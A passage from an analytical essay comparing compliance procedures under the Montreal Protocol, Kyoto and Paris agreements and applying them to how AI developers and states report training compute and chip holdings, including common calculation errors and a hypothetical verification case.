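This is strong evidence that China's figure is too low, but it does not show which of 23 facilities released the gas, or whether officials knew. It also does not prove a breach of the duty to destroy HFC-23, because a government could argue that destroying more was not practicable. To settle these points, someone would have to compare each plant's HCFC-22 output with its incinerator's running hours and measure what leaves the vents.

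The committee could begin without all of that. It could treat a large, well-measured gap the way it treats reported consumption above a limit, and start by asking the government to reconcile its report with the observations plant by plant. Another party could prompt this with a formal complaint, but the complaint would have to name the country, which the parties' decisions on HFC-23 have so far avoided doing.

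## Whether either approach improved reporting

Almost every government now sends the Ozone Secretariat its yearly figures, yet the HFC-23 emissions they report come to less than a tenth of what scientists estimate from atmospheric measurements. A compliance procedure can therefore get governments to report without making their reports accurate. Even when reporting improves, the procedure's effect is hard to isolate, because governments might have reported just as well without it. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about why states comply with treaties, and the two main theories lead to opposite advice on how to treat a state that reports badly.

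### Why states comply

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes set out what scholars call the managerial theory. They start from the fact that states choose their treaties. A government that has negotiated and ratified a treaty usually means to comply, and its officials then follow the rules routinely. When a state falls short, the usual reasons are that the text is unclear, the government lacks money or skilled staff, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. Threats do not clarify rules or train statisticians. Punishment also burdens the states that impose it, and powerful states rarely suffer it. The Chayeses therefore recommend making each state's conduct visible, asking it to explain itself, settling doubts about the rules and paying for help.

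George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, three political scientists, replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that most states comply with most treaties, but said this proves little if the treaties ask for what states would have done anyway. They called a treaty deep if it requires a large departure from that. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating while the others keep their word, and the larger the penalty has to be. In a simplified version of the argument, a state that weighs only its own gains and losses complies if

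chance of being caught × loss if caught > gain from cheating

If cheating brings in $10 million and one cheat in four is caught, the penalty has to exceed $40 million to deter cheating. If a deeper treaty raises the gain to $30 million, it has to exceed $120 million. A mild procedure that works well for a shallow treaty may therefore fail for a deep one.

How demanding a reporting duty is depends on how the reported figure is used. An emissions inventory takes about as much work to compile whether or not states use it for emissions trading. But once a state can sell the difference between its emissions limit and its reported total, it has a reason to underreport.

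Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish international lawyer, raised a different objection in *Breach of Treaty or Non-Compliance?* (1992), an essay on the Montreal procedure. In ordinary treaty law, a serious breach gives the other states the right to demand that it stop, to claim reparation and sometimes to suspend the treaty towards the offender. If a committee calls the same conduct "non-compliance" and looks for an amicable solution, those rights weaken and the obligation itself may start to seem negotiable. The loss is small when a report is late, because the other states have little to claim. It is greater in a case like CFC-11, where the parties never established who had made the gas.

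### Repairs under Kyoto

All five states that lost their Kyoto trading rights over their national systems improved the systems enough to regain those rights. The clearest before-and-after comparison is Bulgaria, whose system improved much more in the few months after its suspension than during years of advice without a penalty. This supports the argument made by Downs and his colleagues.

However, governments often acted when they expected or faced a case, before any penalty, as Bulgaria, Lithuania, Greece and Canada did. A Kyoto case exposed a government's failings and put its trading rights at risk, so either embarrassment or fear of suspension could have led them to act early.

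Slovakia, which kept its right to trade, took almost eleven months to close its case, whereas the five suspended states regained their rights after eight months on average. This is weak evidence that suspension made governments act faster, because Slovakia is the only country in the comparison that wasn't suspended and the reviewers' schedules caused much of the delay in every case.

European Union law is another possible cause of the repairs. Greece, Bulgaria, Romania and Lithuania were all EU members, and the EU had set up its own system for monitoring emissions through a 2004 decision, listed in *EC Compliance with the International Climate Regime*. But Ukraine, which was outside the EU, also repaired its system, so EU law cannot be the whole explanation.

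The managerial theory better explains which states faced enforcement cases. Huggins lists eight states whose cases the enforcement branch had decided by early 2015, and six of them were moving from central planning to a market economy. Such countries made up only 14 of the 38 states that had to submit an initial report under Kyoto. Their governments were short of money and staff, and they had little need to hide emissions. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen, in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016), found that all 36 states that took part to the end met their limits. Much of eastern Europe did so easily because its industry had collapsed after 1990. Bulgaria and Ukraine could have reported honestly, met their limits and still had units to sell.

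Because these governments had spare units to sell, a suspension also cost them more than it would have cost a state with nothing to sell. The two theories are compatible here, since lack of capacity can explain why these governments reported badly, and the threat to their sales can explain why they then found the money to improve.

### Counting cases

The number of enforcement cases is a poor measure of how well states reported. Review teams applied the rules inconsistently, as the enforcement branch complained, so a state without a case may have had an inventory office as weak as Bulgaria's. The teams also persuaded governments to correct many faults before anyone opened a case. Huggins argues that this took over the facilitative branch's work.

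René Lefeber, who cast the only vote against the finding on Greece, assessed the committee's first two years in a chapter of *Non-Compliance Procedures and Mechanisms and the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (edited by Treves, Pineschi and colleagues, 2009). He concluded from the committee's light caseload that Kyoto had made a good start. But as Victor (1996) explains in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, a procedure that nobody uses may be useless, or it may deter states so well that nobody needs it.

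Reporting was also good before the branch punished anyone. *EC Compliance with the International Climate Regime* notes that in 2007, a year before the first suspension, 38 of 41 developed countries had submitted complete emission tables for every year from 1990 to 2005. The suspensions therefore can't have made reports much more complete. They could still have improved the methods behind the tables and the offices that prepared them, which most of the cases concerned. Governments also already knew in 2007 that they would need an adequate inventory to trade, so the prospect of losing that right may have encouraged them to complete the tables.

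### Two Kyoto reports, one on time and one late

Kyoto provides a better test, because nearly the same states owed two reports a year apart. They had to describe progress towards their commitments by 1 January 2006, and most had to submit their initial reports by 1 January 2007. A late progress report could lead only to advice from the facilitative branch, whereas a late initial report delayed when a state could start trading.

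According to UNFCCC (2007), only eight of 37 states delivered the progress report on time. Another 28 had delivered it by 1 May 2007, and one had still not done so. Lefeber counts 32 of 37 initial reports as on time. The share of punctual reports was thus 86 percent when trading depended on the date, compared with 22 percent when nothing did.

This fits the view of Downs and his colleagues that consequences matter, though here the consequence was more a delayed benefit than a punishment. The comparison isn't perfect. The progress report was due on the same day as a long national report on climate policy, and governments may have treated the two as one large task. The initial report drew on inventories that most states already compiled every year, and by 2007 governments had had another year to get organised. Still, it is unlikely that so many of the same governments were unable to write a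 report one January but able to the next.

A late initial report was also a useful warning of later compliance problems. Bulgaria, Canada, Iceland, Romania and Russia missed the deadline, and three of the five later came before the enforcement branch. Of the 32 states that reported on time, only Greece, Lithuania, Slovakia and Ukraine were among the eight that Huggins lists as having come before the branch.

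### The facilitative branch's only early case

The late progress reports also led to the facilitative branch's first case. On 26 May 2006 the committee received a complaint from South Africa, which chaired the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The complaint concerned fifteen developed countries, including Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Russia. South Africa asked the branch to look into the missing reports and consider whether they were an early sign that these countries would exceed their emission limits.

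The branch first had to decide whether to take the case. UNFCCC's *Report to the Compliance Committee on the deliberations in the facilitative branch* (2006) records the objections. South Africa had written on behalf of a group, although the rules provided for submissions by a state. The submission did not clearly name each country it was about, and opponents said it lacked supporting evidence. The complaint's title referred to the treaty article that sets emission limits, so some members suspected that the real accusation was that the fifteen had failed to cut emissions.

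Lefeber finds most of these objections weak. The committee did not adopt formal rules on who could sign a complaint until September 2006, so he thinks it was unfair to reject one in June for breaking them. The secretariat had already told the committee which reports were missing, and a complaint about late reports needed no other evidence. If members thought the suspicion about emission limits went too far, they could have accepted the case and dealt only with the reports.

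The branch's ten members voted electronically on 21 June. Four wanted to proceed, four were against and two abstained. They then split five to five on a motion to drop the case. Either decision needed three-quarters of the votes, so neither passed and the case lapsed. The members agreed, by seven votes to one with two abstentions, not to proceed against Latvia and Slovenia, which had by then reported. Latvia had reported the day before the complaint arrived, so the complaint cannot have prompted its report. Slovenia reported on 12 June, twelve days after the secretariat passed the complaint on, and may have been responding to it.

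Lefeber blames politics among the members for the branch's failure to act responsibly. He also faults the voting rule, under which a deadlock had the same effect as a decision to do nothing. This flaw would have been worse in the enforcement branch, because a dispute over an adjustment requires someone to choose a figure. He suggests that the reviewers' figure should stand if the members cannot agree.

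The committee was also short of resources. By September 2006 it had received $50,000 of the $697,160 in voluntary contributions it needed for extra meetings and other costs, according to the UNFCCC. The branch's vice-chair resigned between the two meetings that discussed the complaint. In the following years, no other state and no review team sent the branch a case. In 2010 the branch wrote to Monaco on its own initiative to offer help with a late national report, and Monaco appears to have accepted its involvement.

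The branch had no fund to pay for a statistician and no staff to send, and it never offered advice in its first case, so its record does not show that help works less well than punishment. The Montreal Protocol, which had money, was a much better test of the Chayeses' approach.

### Money and threats in the early ozone years

Victor studied the Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee from its creation in 1990 to the end of 1995, using its reports and interviews with people who knew it well. He credits its meetings with some effect. In 1993 the committee invited nine states to explain why they had not sent their baseline data. Six came, and five of those brought the data or had sent them shortly before. In 1994 it invited seven states. Five came, and three had recently reported. Having to send an official to explain the gap on a set date seems to have made governments that were able to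 report do so sooner. Five states did not appear over the two years, although Victor counts four that failed to cooperate in his summary.

He nevertheless considers the Multilateral Fund far more important for developing countries than the committee. The Fund paid for the collection of baseline data, often by outside consultants, and by 1995 every developing country with a long-standing Fund programme had reported its baseline. As the Chayeses would expect, the states that still had large gaps were mostly those that had not yet received money from the Fund or had only recently begun to receive it.

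But the money was conditional on reporting, and in a few cases the effect of that condition is visible. Mauritania had repeatedly failed to supply its baseline data, but did so within days of the committee recommending the withdrawal of its Article 5 status, on which its access to the Fund depended. That speed suggests that Mauritania either had the figures or could have estimated them earlier, so lack of capacity does not fully explain its silence. Russia ignored repeated requests for figures, even estimates, until the committee refused to approve its plan for returning to compliance unless it supplied them. Russia needed that approval to receive money from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that was paying for the phase-out in former communist countries.

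Even some governments that had not joined the Montreal Protocol, and so had no duty to report, sent in data. The treaty restricted trade with non-members but exempted those that could show they were keeping to its limits, so they could lose trade if they didn't report. The committee examined figures from 22 non-members and accepted those from 13 as sufficient.

No such condition applied to yearly data. In 1994 a third of the parties had not reported their figures for 1992, and in 1995 about half had not reported those for 1993. The committee did little about this at the time. Baseline reporting was backed by funding, face-to-face questioning and a threat, while yearly reporting had some of the funding and little else. This again suggests that the threat helped, but baseline data also had to be reported only once, whereas yearly reporting needs a lasting office.

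Since then the parties have achieved nearly complete yearly reporting without making it a condition of Article 5 status. For 2024, 170 of 198 parties met the legal deadline, and all but one had reported by July 2026. Over the intervening three decades, governments had funding, training and practice. The committee's reminders and the yearly decisions naming late states may also have contributed, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the funding. The record shows that a treaty can get almost every state to report on time or soon after without suspending any for being late.

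Money could not solve every problem, because rich countries had reporting trouble too. Italy's bureaucracy struggled to compile its data, and the European Community had difficulty tracking trade among its members. The Fund's condition could not influence rich countries either, since they received nothing from it.

None of this concerned accuracy. According to Victor, up to 1995 neither the Montreal Protocol's Secretariat nor any party had formally challenged a reported figure, and the committee had not checked one. Many observers privately doubted Russia's numbers but could not verify them. Kyoto's reviewers recalculated estimates and inspected archives, so a Kyoto report that passed review deserved more trust than an unchecked ozone report.

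### Governments chose the procedures they would face

States were not randomly assigned to the two procedures, so comparing their results is not a fair test. Kyoto's reporting rules applied to industrialised countries that had compiled inventories for years, while the Montreal Protocol covered almost every country. The treaties' compliance bodies also started with different problems. As early as 1996, Victor observed that climate reports were relatively complete but hard to compare, whereas ozone reports were often missing.

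Governments also shaped the procedures to suit themselves. Norway and a few others wanted a tougher system for the Montreal Protocol, but states that doubted their own ability to comply weakened it, and several Latin American governments distrusted a strict process. The United States had once proposed an elaborate procedure, but lost interest when it realised that a strong committee might find it in breach over its payments to the Fund. Poor capacity may have caused both the weak reporting and the mild procedure. If so, a simple comparison of the two treaties would make the mild procedure look less effective than it is.

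This history also complicates the advice of Downs and his colleagues, who argued that deep commitments need strong enforcement. The ozone negotiators had already agreed on demanding limits, and Victor thinks this made many governments more afraid of a strong committee. He proposes negotiating the limits and the procedure together, so that governments don't already know they are bound by the limits while they can still weaken the procedure.

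The stakes also differed, because buyers of Kyoto units needed immediate protection from bad figures, whereas a late report under the Montreal Protocol usually harmed nobody directly. North Korea's suspension adds little evidence about reporting because it was mainly a response to excess production and consumption.

### The Paris Agreement's committee

When governments replaced Kyoto's system with the Paris Agreement, they dropped suspension. The Paris committee can open a case on its own when a mandatory report is missing, so it does not need a complaint like South Africa's. It then writes to the government, asks what went wrong, and offers to consult. It cannot extend a deadline or take away a right.

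The Paris Agreement's compliance committee faced its first large test with the first biennial transparency reports, due on 31 December 2024. States use these reports to set out their emissions and progress every two years. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion, but about 120 other states have a firm duty to report. In April 2025 the committee found that 37 of these had not sent everything required, including 30 that had sent no emissions inventory, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). Another eleven had reported late. About 72 states, or 60 percent, had therefore met the deadline.

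The committee also pursues states that have not submitted a new climate plan, which was due in February 2025. UNFCCC's *Report of the 15th meeting* (2025) and UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) allow the count to continue:

| End of committee meeting | States without a new plan | States with a mandatory report missing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 171 | 37 |
| July 2025 | 163 | 33 |
| October 2025 | 130 | 28 |
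| March 2026 | 55 | 15 |
| July 2026 | 45 | 14 |

Christine Adam, the UN climate secretariat's chief lawyer, credited the committee with getting 50 cases resolved in 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026). That number matches the 41 plans and nine reports that arrived between April and October. C2ES, an American climate policy institute, also argues that the committee raised compliance significantly. It counts 208 failures in 2025, of which about 59 remained in August 2026. A state that lacked both a plan and a report counts as two failures.

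The number of cases fell, but the committee may not have caused most of the decline. The largest drop in missing plans came between October 2025 and March 2026, a period that included the yearly climate summit in Belém, where governments without a plan would have faced questions anyway. Late reports also tend to arrive eventually. When Kyoto's facilitative branch failed to act in 2006, 28 of the 29 late progress reports still came in within 16 months of the deadline. The Paris committee wrote to every state concerned, and 14 of the 48 late reports were still incomplete after 18 months. The letters may still have helped, since many of the Paris committee's states are poorer than Kyoto's were, but a shrinking backlog is weak evidence that they did.

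The Capacity-building Initiative for Transparency, an international programme, had secured funding for every developing country's first and second reports, according to C2ES's *Paris Agreement Progress* (2025). Even so, governments told the committee that they were short of staff and money, had trouble getting the funds, and lacked working inventory systems. Some cited armed conflict or a change of government. Secured funding may reach a ministry long after the reporting deadline, and it cannot offset the disruption of a war.

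These explanations came from governments that replied. By July 2026, twelve states that lacked a plan, a report or both had not answered any of the Paris committee's letters. As in March, the committee's members disagreed about whether to name them. They invited the twelve to a consultation in September and postponed the decision until then. The parties to the Montreal Protocol named four states within six weeks of the deadline for their 2024 data. A non-punitive committee can still publish a list of names, so the Paris committee is being more cautious than its lack of penalties requires.

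The committee has even less power over reports that are submitted but poor. It may discuss "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules only if the state consents. In July 2026 it had 43 expert reviews to consider, but its members were still working out what "significant" and "persistent" mean. Under Kyoto, a state could lose its trading rights for serious faults of this kind, whether or not it consented.

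The second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). That deadline will be the first chance to see whether states that the committee pursued over their first report send the next one on time.

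## What AI compute reports contain and how they go wrong

No treaty requires states to declare the computing power they use for AI. Existing compute reports go from companies to regulators, and as of December 2026 the European Union had the clearest requirement for companies to report an actual figure. Proposed international agreements would also require governments to declare chips, buildings and training runs. All of these reports resemble emissions inventories, because those bound by the rules calculate the figures from their own records.

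### The European duty to notify

During training, chips repeatedly adjust an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Regulators measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it.

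According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total compute for a large training run before it starts, since they have to reserve chips long in advance. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must track their actual use and notify the Commission if the total crosses it. The notification gives the amount to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it. Developers file it through a confidential online platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, so outside researchers cannot check the figure against their own information.

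Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and can fine a developer that fails to notify.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. That spring, governments and the European Parliament had amended the AI Act to postpone its rules on high-risk systems, but they left the dates for the duties on general-purpose models unchanged, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also opened a whistleblower channel. An employee who has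 seen the training logs could use it to alert the office to a false figure that looks plausible to outsiders.

The threshold dates from 2023, and developers have since greatly increased the compute they use. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. Leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. A developer that is a hundred times over the threshold will have to notify even if its compute estimate is off by a factor of two. Such errors matter much more for smaller developers, whose models are close to the threshold.

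### American rules

California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). California's law counts the original training run and any further training through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The state uses the figure mainly to decide which developers the law covers. Those developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and notify the authorities of serious incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). A developer therefore has to calculate its compute to know whether the law applies, even if it never reports the result to the state.

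New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley. Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator. The statement covers the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately held, its ownership, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

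The federal government briefly imposed a broader reporting duty. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized them, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has not replaced it. In late November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP because it could burden smaller developers.

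### What states would declare under a treaty

The most detailed treaty drafts come from people who want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. One is If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It uses the H100 as its unit of account, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100-equivalent. The main duties are:

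| What states declare | Size at which the duty begins | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or working together | List them and move them to declared facilities within 120 days |
| Facilities | Any site with such a cluster | Declare it and allow inspections |
| Training runs | 10^22 FLOP | Report each run in advance, with its code and an estimate of the total FLOP |

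The draft requires reports at a thousandth of the EU's threshold. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of that threshold, and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP.

The limit on undeclared chips fits these thresholds quite well. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, but five years to reach 10^24. The owner of a small cluster could therefore break the reporting rule unnoticed, but could hardly carry out a banned run.

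*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two thresholds for training runs in its plan for a coalition led by the United States and China. The match is weak evidence that the thresholds are right, because Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. The website calls its numbers guesses. Scher and his colleagues do not expect declarations to be enough, so they would also have intelligence agencies and police look for undeclared chips, using supply records, power consumption data, whistleblowers and inspections.

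*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) makes a more modest proposal that would start with companies. AI developers would publish, perhaps every two weeks, how they divide their compute among serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and other uses. Each developer would log every job with its chip type and hours, and an outside auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen think extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent, even if a developer tried to cheat, but nobody has yet shown this in practice.

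### From chips to FLOP

The Commission's first method for calculating training compute multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × fraction of peak speed achieved

Chips never reach their peak speed for a whole run, because they have to wait for data and for each other. Suppose a developer trains a model on 4,000 H100s for 60 days. The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and the developer's chips achieve 40 percent of that. Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds, so the total is

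4,000 × 5,184,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the European threshold. Other values for the peak speed or the fraction give very different results for the same chips and the same 60 days:

| Peak speed entered, in trillions of operations a second | Fraction entered | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 989 | 40% | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| 989 | 50% | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| 1,979 | 40% | 1.64 × 10^25 |
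| 989 | 95% | 1.95 × 10^25 |

The run crosses the threshold when the fraction reaches just under 49 percent. The number of chips and the length of the run appear in invoices and schedules, but the fraction depends on measurements that only the developer has. In one of its own examples, the European Commission knew only that the developer had used H100s for 370,000 chip-hours, so it assumed a fraction of 50 percent.

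An estimate can be accurate enough for the Commission and still wrongly place a model below the threshold. If the developer reports 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure is 30 percent higher, which is within the permitted margin of error, the run took 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer still has to notify the Commission once its records show that the model is over the threshold.

The third row of the table mistakenly uses the "sparse" rating that Nvidia also publishes. This rating applies when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Ordinary training does not work this way, so using the sparse rating doubles the result. The last row takes the fraction from a standard monitoring screen. Such screens often show the share of time a chip is busy, which can be 95 percent even if the chip is working at less than half its peak speed.

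Either mistake would give the developer extra duties for a model below the threshold. The reverse mistake would help the developer. If engineers measure utilization as 20 percent of the sparse rating and a colleague multiplies that percentage by the ordinary rating, the report gives 4.1 × 10^24, half the true amount.

A regulator can catch both kinds of mistake with the Commission's second method, which does not use chip speeds. For many language models,

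training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.7 trillion tokens (words and word fragments) takes about 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer's calculation from chips gives twice as much, the regulator should ask which speed rating the developer used. A smaller difference may have a legitimate explanation, because chips often repeat some calculations to save memory. These repeats can add up to a third to the chips' work, and the Commission does not require developers to count them.

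A figure based on 1,979 trillion operations per second may be correct, because that is also the H100's ordinary speed for calculations with shorter, 8-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers. Before halving such a figure, the regulator should check the training logs to see which number format the developer used.

### Leased chips

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, so the same chips may be reported twice or not at all. Suppose a cloud company owns 10,000 chips and leases 4,000 of them to a developer. If the owner reports every chip it owns and the developer reports every chip it uses, the national total is 14,000. If each assumes the other will report the leased chips, the total is 6,000. The overcount resembles Zambia's double counting of refrigerant mixtures.

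Comparing the two companies' leases, bills and registers of serial numbers would expose either mistake. If a serial number appears twice, the chip has been counted twice. To find a chip missing from all of these records, investigators need to check the manufacturer's sales records or visit the building.

Double counting makes a country look closer to a limit on chips than it is, so its government has a reason to correct the figure. Leaving the chips out of a report benefits the tenant most, because the tenant could train a model on hardware no official knows about. The cloud company also gains if declaring them would bring inspectors into its building.

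The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It website could allow this error across borders. It makes each government responsible for chip clusters in its territory and for training runs by any company within its jurisdiction. If a company in one country rents chips in another, both governments might report the run, or each might leave it to the other. The EU's notification avoids most of this problem because it covers a model, and the developer has to count all the compute that went into that model, whoever owned the chips.

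Dean and Larsen list using outside compute among the ways of evading their scheme that worry them most, partly because a company can do it without explicitly lying. They suggest that companies state in their reports that they are not doing this. A false statement would be easier to punish than an omission from a table.

### Converting between chip types

If a limit is set in H100-equivalents, every other chip has to be converted into H100s. The treaty draft does this with a rating, which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. The H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its rating is 990 times 16, or 15,840. It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, but the numbers are half as long, so the rating is the same. An official who multiplied the 8-bit speed by 16 bits would double the rating, much as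 Belize's staff inflated their refrigerant figures by using the wrong unit conversions.

Even rounding can decide a case. Nvidia's older A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, but the Commission rounds this to 300 in one of its examples. For a facility with 52 A100s, the two figures give

52 × 312 ÷ 990 = 16.4

52 × 300 ÷ 990 = 15.8

The government must declare the facility under the first figure, which puts it above 16 H100-equivalents, but not under the second. The lower figure benefits the owner and a government that wants to keep the site private.

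This error is the easiest to find, because anyone with a list of the chips and the manufacturers' specifications can repeat the calculation. For this reason, Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their conversion ratios. A harder problem is that a chip's usefulness for training depends on more than its peak speed. Two chips with the same peak speed may differ in memory or in how quickly they exchange data, so a report can follow the conversion rule exactly and still give a poor picture of what a cluster can do.

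### Spares and late deliveries

Manufacturers count chips when they ship them, while data centre operators may count them when they switch them on. Suppose a supplier has shipped 23,000 chips to a country whose government declares 20,000. Delivery records show that 1,800 were still in transit on the reporting date, and a warehouse list shows another 700 in storage as spares. That leaves 500 to explain. Someone may have returned them as faulty, sold them abroad or hidden them.

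The right total depends on what the rule counts. The treaty draft limits chips that are in one place, whether or not they are plugged in, so the 700 spares belong in the declaration if they are stored together. The EU counts only the chips that a developer used in training, so it would leave out the spares. A treaty on chips would need a rule as clear as the Montreal Protocol's, which counts imports on arrival.

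A government or company that leaves spare chips out of its report has a reserve that it could later use without anyone noticing. Customs papers, delivery notes and a physical count would expose the omission, but power data would not, because chips in storage use no electricity.

A company can also benefit from overcounting if the rule limits a share of its compute. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company cuts research on more capable AI from 66 to 20 percent of its compute. Suppose another company with the same 20 percent limit uses 25,000 of its 100,000 chips for such research. If it also reports 25,000 idle chips that it has ordered but not received, the reported share falls from 25 to 20 percent. Auditors would therefore have to check the idle chips as carefully as the busy ones. Dean and Larsen's sample report puts 7 percent of compute in the idle category, slightly more than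 the total error they hope to achieve.

### Runs left out

A developer can correctly calculate the compute for its main training run and still report too little by leaving out other work. Developers often use existing models to generate training data, and they train the new model further after the main run. The European Commission requires them to count the compute for both, except when the generated data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100.

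Suppose the main run took 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, generating the data took 1.2 × 10^24, and further training took 1.0 × 10^24. The total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If the developer kept a tenth of the data and counted only the compute for that tenth, it would report 9.3 × 10^24 and conclude that it did not have to notify. An engineer could easily make this mistake in good faith, since the discarded data was never used to train the model.

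Other omissions are legal. Developers need not count compute used for exploratory experiments that only informed their researchers, failed attempts at generating data, or safety tests. If they train a small model to imitate a larger one, they can also leave out the compute used to train the larger one. This last exception is generous because much of the small model's ability may come from the larger model's training.

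Under the treaty draft, by contrast, states would have to report any experiment of 10^22 FLOP or more that changes a model's parameters, even if it produced nothing useful. A developer that sent the same list of runs to the EU and the treaty's agency could therefore meet the EU's requirements but break the agency's rules.

The developer benefits most when a run is missing from a report, since it may avoid notification, a safety review or a ban. The best evidence would be the logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips and saved copies of the model from different stages of training. Dean and Larsen propose that each log entry point to the jobs it started, so that an auditor could trace the finished model back to earlier work.

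The developer usually keeps all these records itself. Manufacturers know how many chips they have shipped, and cloud companies know what they have leased, but neither can easily tell whether a customer spent a month on a failed experiment or on the first stage of a new model. Comparing a company's total chip-hours with the chip-hours in its reported runs could reveal that some work is missing. If a company had 4,000 chips switched on for 90 days and its reported runs account for only 60 of those days, it should be able to show what the chips did for the other 30.

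## Both procedures applied to an error in AI compute reporting

In this hypothetical case, a treaty requires its members to declare the AI chips at every large site, and one state declares a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity data suggest that the site has 130,000. The other 30,000 may belong to a tenant who rents a hall in the building and was never asked for a list. Alternatively, the operator or the government may be hiding them.

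### Is the gap real?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, a site with a steady draw of 130 megawatts would have

130,000 kilowatts ÷ 1 kilowatt = 130,000 chips

But a site's electricity also runs its cooling. If the total comes to 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 100,000 chips need 130 megawatts, and nothing is missing from the report. The estimate can also be too low, because newer chips usually do more calculations per watt, so the same electricity could supply more H100-equivalents. Power data can therefore justify questioning a reported figure, but it isn't enough to show whether the figure is wrong.

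Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre with today's technology if the government let them in. Chips are easier to check than emissions in this respect because they stay in their racks until someone moves them, whereas the gas had already dispersed when Kyoto's reviewers examined a year's emissions. A count does not show how the chips have been used. For that, inspectors need the operator's logs, which are more sensitive and easier to falsify.

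### The case under Kyoto's rules

Reviewers would ask the state to explain the difference and to send the operator's inventory and leases, along with the electricity bills for each hall. If the state found the tenant and added the missing chips within six weeks, the matter would normally end there.

If the state sent no acceptable figure, the reviewers would substitute their own. Suppose that estimates from power data are usually uncertain by 10 to 30 percent. Kyoto's factor for that range was 1.06, which gives

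130,000 × 1.06 = 137,800 chips

Kyoto's reviewers could not have done this based on an outside measurement alone, but they could treat a refusal to supply records as a fault. A compute treaty would have to specify whether power data alone are enough.

Kyoto's 7 percent test would also work badly for chips. The substituted figure is 37.8 percent above the declaration for this site, but Kyoto compared errors with the national total. The same gap would therefore pass in a state that had declared more than 540,000 chips in total and fail in one that had declared fewer. The missing chips could train the same model in either country, so a compute treaty should set this limit as a number of chips.

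If the state failed, the case would go to a body like the enforcement branch. The state would lose some right until reviewers returned and confirmed that its officials could track the chips in the country. Greece's suspension began 108 days after the committee received the question and lasted 210 days.

### The case under Montreal's rules

The secretariat would write to the state, which would normally have three months to reply. A committee that meets twice a year would then consider the reply, and only the yearly meeting of all members could declare the state in non-compliance.

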